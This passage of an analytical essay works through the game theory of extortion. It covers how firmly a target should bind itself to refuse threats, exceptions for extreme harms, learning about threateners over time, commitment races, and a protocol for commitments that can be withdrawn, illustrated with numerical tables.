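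Unfortunately, the expectation that the government will concede can also sustain itself. Kidnappers who expect concessions take hostages too, and the government in the running example does better by conceding as long as fewer than 90 percent of hostage-takers are killers. A pledge might then be useful for moving everyone from one set of expectations to the other, after which the government would have no reason to break it. That no longer holds once some of the undeterred hostage-takers would release their hostages in return for concessions.

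### Choosing firmness for a mixed population

A target can bind itself to refuse some fraction of threats, and the best fraction depends on how many people each level of firmness deters. For each potential threatener, the target loses on average

(share still threatening) × [(1 − *b*)*c* + *b·d*].

Suppose that a firmness of 0.2 deters 60 percent of potential threateners, a firmness of 0.6 deters another 30 percent, and nothing deters the last 10 percent. With a concession cost of 10, the target's average losses are:

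| Firmness (*b*) | Share still threatening | Loss if *d* = 100 | Loss if *d* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 11.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 30 |

At a harm of 100, full binding does no better than always conceding, even though it deters 90 percent of potential threateners. A firmness of 0.6 deters the same threateners and loses about a third less than either. This advantage disappears at a harm of 160, where a firmness of 0.6 loses as much as always conceding. At a harm of 300, the target does best not to bind itself at all.

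Weak binding can be worse than none. At 0.2, the target has deterred most of its threateners, but it refuses a fifth of the 40 percent who remain, and the harm from those refusals outweighs the savings. The target does even worse just below a threshold. At 0.59, it loses about 25 per potential threatener, because it refuses almost as often as it would at 0.6 but doesn't deter the group that drops out there. The only levels worth considering are therefore zero and the points at which another group drops out. Full binding can be best only if some threateners drop out at nothing less, which happens when they lose almost nothing by carrying out a threat.

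Game theorists call this kind of problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be random, and a follower sees it and responds. In the Bayesian version, the leader doesn't know what the follower wants, called the follower's type, but has a probability for each possible type. Here the target is the leader, its firmness is the strategy, and the three groups are the types. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on such games to schedule their work. Finding the best commitment is computationally hard in general, but a target that only has to choose its firmness can check each threshold.

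At a threshold, the leader's payoff depends on which response an indifferent follower chooses. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a leader commits to playing one of two actions with probability *p*. It earns 3 + *p* while *p* is below one half, but only 1 + *p* above that, because the follower switches to a different response. The best commitment is exactly one half, which earns the leader 3.5, compared with 2 without commitment, but only if the indifferent follower chooses the response that suits the leader.

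*Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this is typical. In almost all games, a best commitment that involves randomizing is unstable, so the leader can lose a great deal if the follower's choice is slightly imperfect. If the target in the table sets its firmness at 0.6 and the middle group threatens anyway, the target loses 25.6 per potential threatener instead of 6.4. Raising firmness to 0.65 adds only 0.45 to the 6.4 loss, so it is worthwhile if there is more than about a 2 percent chance that the middle group would threaten at 0.6.

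A government can also vary how much it concedes. Sandler and Arce model one that must make a single offer without knowing whether it faces moderates or hardliners. Suppose moderates would settle for 10 and hardliners for 30. If hardliners reject an offer, they turn to violence and each side loses 15, while a settlement with them is worth 35 to the government. Under Sandler and Arce's formula, the government should offer 10 if it thinks the chance of facing hardliners is at most 50 percent. Moderates accept this offer and hardliners start a campaign of violence, so a reasonable gamble can leave the government facing only its most dangerous opponents.

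### Exceptions for extreme harm

A target could bind itself to refuse ordinary threats but reserve the right to concede when the harm would be enormous. Suppose the harm is 20 nine times in ten and 820 otherwise, which again averages 100. The target loses an average of 100 per undeterred threatener if it refuses every threat, but 19 if it concedes only to the large ones, so the exception saves 81.

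The exception also attracts responsive threateners who can make the large threat, and the target loses 10 to each of them. With 100 potential threateners, of whom 5 are undeterred, the exception reduces the target's losses to the undeterred by 405, so it is worthwhile if the responsive threateners it attracts make up less than about 40 percent of all potential threateners. Few people can credibly threaten to black out a region, so an exception for that might attract almost nobody, whereas an exception for threats to kill a hostage would attract nearly every kidnapper.

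The target can limit the damage by still refusing some of the large threats at random. If responsive threateners gain 10 from a concession and lose 40 by carrying out a threat, refusing a fifth of large threats is just enough to keep them away. The target's total losses are then:

| Responsive threateners able to make the large threat | Refuse every threat | Concede to all large threats | Concede to four in five large threats |
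|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 95 | 176 |
| 5% | 500 | 145 | 176 |
| 20% | 500 | 295 | 176 |
| 40% | 500 | 495 | 176 |
| 95% | 500 | 1,045 | 176 |

Conceding to every large threat is better than this only when fewer than about 8 percent of potential threateners are both responsive and able to make large threats. But a target that randomizes will be even more tempted to ignore the draw when refusing means losing 820.

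These figures assume that a concession always prevents the harm. If one large threat in twenty ends in disaster even after the target concedes, the target loses an average of 51 to each newcomer instead of 10. The exception is then better than refusing everything only if newcomers make up less than about 7.5 percent of potential threateners, down from 40 percent. The target also has to judge how large the harm would really be. If it can't, anyone who can make a small threat will describe it as a large one, and the exception will cover everybody.

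Punishing the target for conceding, as Lapan and Sandler suggested, creates an exception without anyone having to write it down. In this example, the target loses 10 more by refusing a small threat than by conceding, and 810 more by refusing a large one. Any fine between those amounts will make it refuse the small threats and concede to the large ones. However, a fine of 100 that the target really loses adds 100 to its loss from every concession, and the exception is then worthwhile only if newcomers are below about 3 percent.

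It is better to penalize the person who decides whether to concede than the party that would suffer the threatened harm. A minister who would lose office for conceding is bound, and the country suffers no additional penalty if the minister gives in to save a city. Elections may already provide some of this binding. Laster suggests that a "strong" government, one that always stands firm, could be one whose voters would remove it for giving in to terrorists. But the same voters might also remove it for letting the hostages die, and then the election would not commit it to standing firm.

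### Waiting to learn who the threateners are

So far the target has known how its threateners divide into groups. Suppose instead that it sees a 90 percent chance of facing the population described above and a 10 percent chance of facing a more stubborn one. In the stubborn population, a firmness of 0.2 deters 40 percent, a firmness of 0.6 deters another 20 percent, and nothing deters the remaining 40 percent. If the harm is 100, a target with a firmness of 0.6 loses 25.6 per potential threatener against the stubborn population. It would lose only 10 if it didn't bind itself.

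Assume that the same number of people consider threatening the target each year, and that after one year it finds out which population it faces. Its average losses per potential threatener are:

| Policy | First year | Each later year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bind | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Bind permanently now | 8.3 | 8.3 | 83 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 10 | 6.8 | 71 |
| Bind for one year, then decide | 8.3 | 6.8 | 69 |

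Binding permanently is better than waiting if the policy has to last only two years, but waiting is better if it has to last three years or more. Binding for one year is the best of the three if a one-year commitment deters people as well as a permanent one.

Waiting helps only if the target learns something in the meantime. A target that concedes to everyone learns very little from the threats it receives, because everyone threatens it whichever population it faces. It would have to find out in some other way what its threateners stand to lose, perhaps from investigators or from the experience of firmer targets. It would learn much more from a year at a firmness of 0.6, because 10 percent of potential threateners would still threaten it in one population and 40 percent in the other.

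Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, study a leader who starts knowing nothing about the followers. A new follower arrives each round, with a type drawn at random. They show that if the leader sees only what each follower does, in some games no learning method avoids enormous losses. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the loss can be on the order of 2⁶⁴, since the leader may have to try a vast number of strategies before finding the one that works. If the leader also learns each follower's type, the average loss per round from not knowing the game shrinks toward zero.

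The bad result applies to the worst games. Choosing a level of firmness is much easier, because greater firmness never attracts a responsive threatener who can see it. The number of threats can therefore only fall as firmness rises, and the target can look for the points at which it drops. But seeing a threatener's acts is still different from learning her type, and the target may learn more by catching an extortionist and finding out what she was prepared to do than by counting threats for years.

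A threatener who comes back repeatedly can also mislead a target that is trying to learn about her. Suppose she gains 10 from each concession and would lose 40 by carrying out a threat. If the target tries refusing her, she could carry out the threat once to convince the target that nothing deters her. If the target then gives in every time, the fifth concession puts her ahead overall.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, start from the well-known result that a shopkeeper who sells repeatedly to one patient, calculating customer can't profit from learning what the customer would pay, because the customer will turn down good prices to get better ones later. They find that this result is unusual. In randomly generated games with many possible types of follower (the customer's role), the leader (the shopkeeper's role) can almost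 always gain by learning. But they assume that the leader can commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. When it can't, followers hide more, much as workers hold back when they expect a good month to only raise their quota. Learning also generally doesn't help a leader who cares only about the worst case.

Extortion could resemble the shopkeeper's problem more than a random game, since each side is trying to discover the other's breaking point. A later model by Lapan and Sandler, which Sandler and Arce describe, is more encouraging. In it, a government doesn't know how strong a terrorist group is and judges its strength from its first attacks. The government gives in if those attacks exceed a certain level, and it prefers this policy to never giving in. A weak group sometimes fools the government by using all its resources in the first attacks. Good intelligence is valuable because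 it makes this mistake rarer.

A target that can't put reliable probabilities on the populations may want a policy that is tolerable in either. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) lists several methods for this situation, including some based on regret, the difference between what a policy loses and what the best one would have lost. In the example, never binding has a regret of 3.6 in the first population and none in the stubborn one, while a firmness of 0.6 has none in the first and 15.6 in the stubborn one. A cautious target would stay unbound, even though binding is the better choice for a target that is 90 percent sure it faces the first population.

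### Binding too late or on a mistaken belief

The table does not account for threateners committing themselves while the target waits. Suppose that 5 of 100 potential threateners are undeterred at the start, and that each month one more commits irrevocably to a threat. If the target adopts rigid refusal after five months, 10 threats will still be carried out, and it will lose as much as it would by always conceding. If it waits longer, rigid refusal is worse than always conceding. The target could instead refuse only threats made after it bound itself and concede to older ones, but every threatener would then claim that her threat was an older one.

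An agent that binds itself early has less information when it does so, which is the trade-off behind Kokotajlo's commitment races. Updateless decision theory favors binding at the earliest moment. Critics reply that an agent's initial beliefs will omit a great deal, especially about other agents, whose reasoning may be as complicated as its own. In the example, a target that bound itself permanently because it was 90 percent sure, and was wrong, would lose 25.6 per potential threatener every year instead of the 10 it could have lost. It would keep to the policy even after the evidence against it became overwhelming.

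An updateless agent can partly answer this by choosing a policy that depends on what it learns, such as being firmer in years when few people ignore its refusals. But the policy can cover only possibilities the agent thought of at the start. And if the policy lets the agent respond to everything it learns, the agent will also respond when it learns that a threatener has bound herself, which the policy was supposed to prevent.

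The target might do better to separate evidence about one threatener's commitment from evidence about how many threateners overall ignore refusals. A single threatener can easily commit herself and announce it, but she can do little to change the overall number. She would therefore find it hard to exploit a policy that responds to that number and ignores her own commitment. For example, an insurer that covers thousands of firms could bind itself to a fixed rule for when to refuse and when to pay, and revise the rule once a year from its records.

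### Commitments that can be withdrawn

A commitment with a notice period works this way. If a law against paying ransoms takes a year to repeal, nobody can change it in time for a crisis that lasts a week, but a government can still abandon it if it proves a mistake. The notice period has to be longer than threateners can wait. A month would be plenty against malware that watches a stolen token for a day, but it would do little against the hostage-takers in Syria who held Federico Motka for 14 months. They could hold their captives until the repeal took effect, and might even treat them worse to speed up the repeal.

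One proposed protocol would make both sides' commitments tentative at first. A shared registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, records when each party commits. Commitments become binding only after a fixed period. Before it ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The party that committed later may make its decision conditional on the earlier party's.

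Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken and throw out their steering wheels a second apart, neither having seen the other do it. Normally they would crash and each lose 100. Under the protocol, Bob learns that he was second and submits a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. She keeps hers, so Bob swerves and loses 20.

A target that has already registered its refusal could benefit substantially. In the earlier example, where some threateners didn't know or believe the policy, rigid refusal lost 1,450. If all the mistaken threateners withdrew during the tentative period, rigid refusal would lose only 500. But if the threatener registers first, the protocol puts the same pressure on the target to back down. The protocol reduces the number of threats carried out, but whoever commits first still has the advantage. Targets would have to register their refusals as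 soon as the registry opened, and extortionists would have just as much reason to register early.

The protocol also works only if nobody can bind themselves more easily outside it. Anyone who learns a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment, a rule meant to stop a party from showing its decision to its opponent in advance. A party could get around this by publicly instructing a trustworthy agent to submit the decision and keep the seal secret. Someone who wants a reputation for ruthlessness may also refuse to back down after committing second. And an extortionist who profits from threats that the target can't escape has no reason to use the registry unless others refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't.
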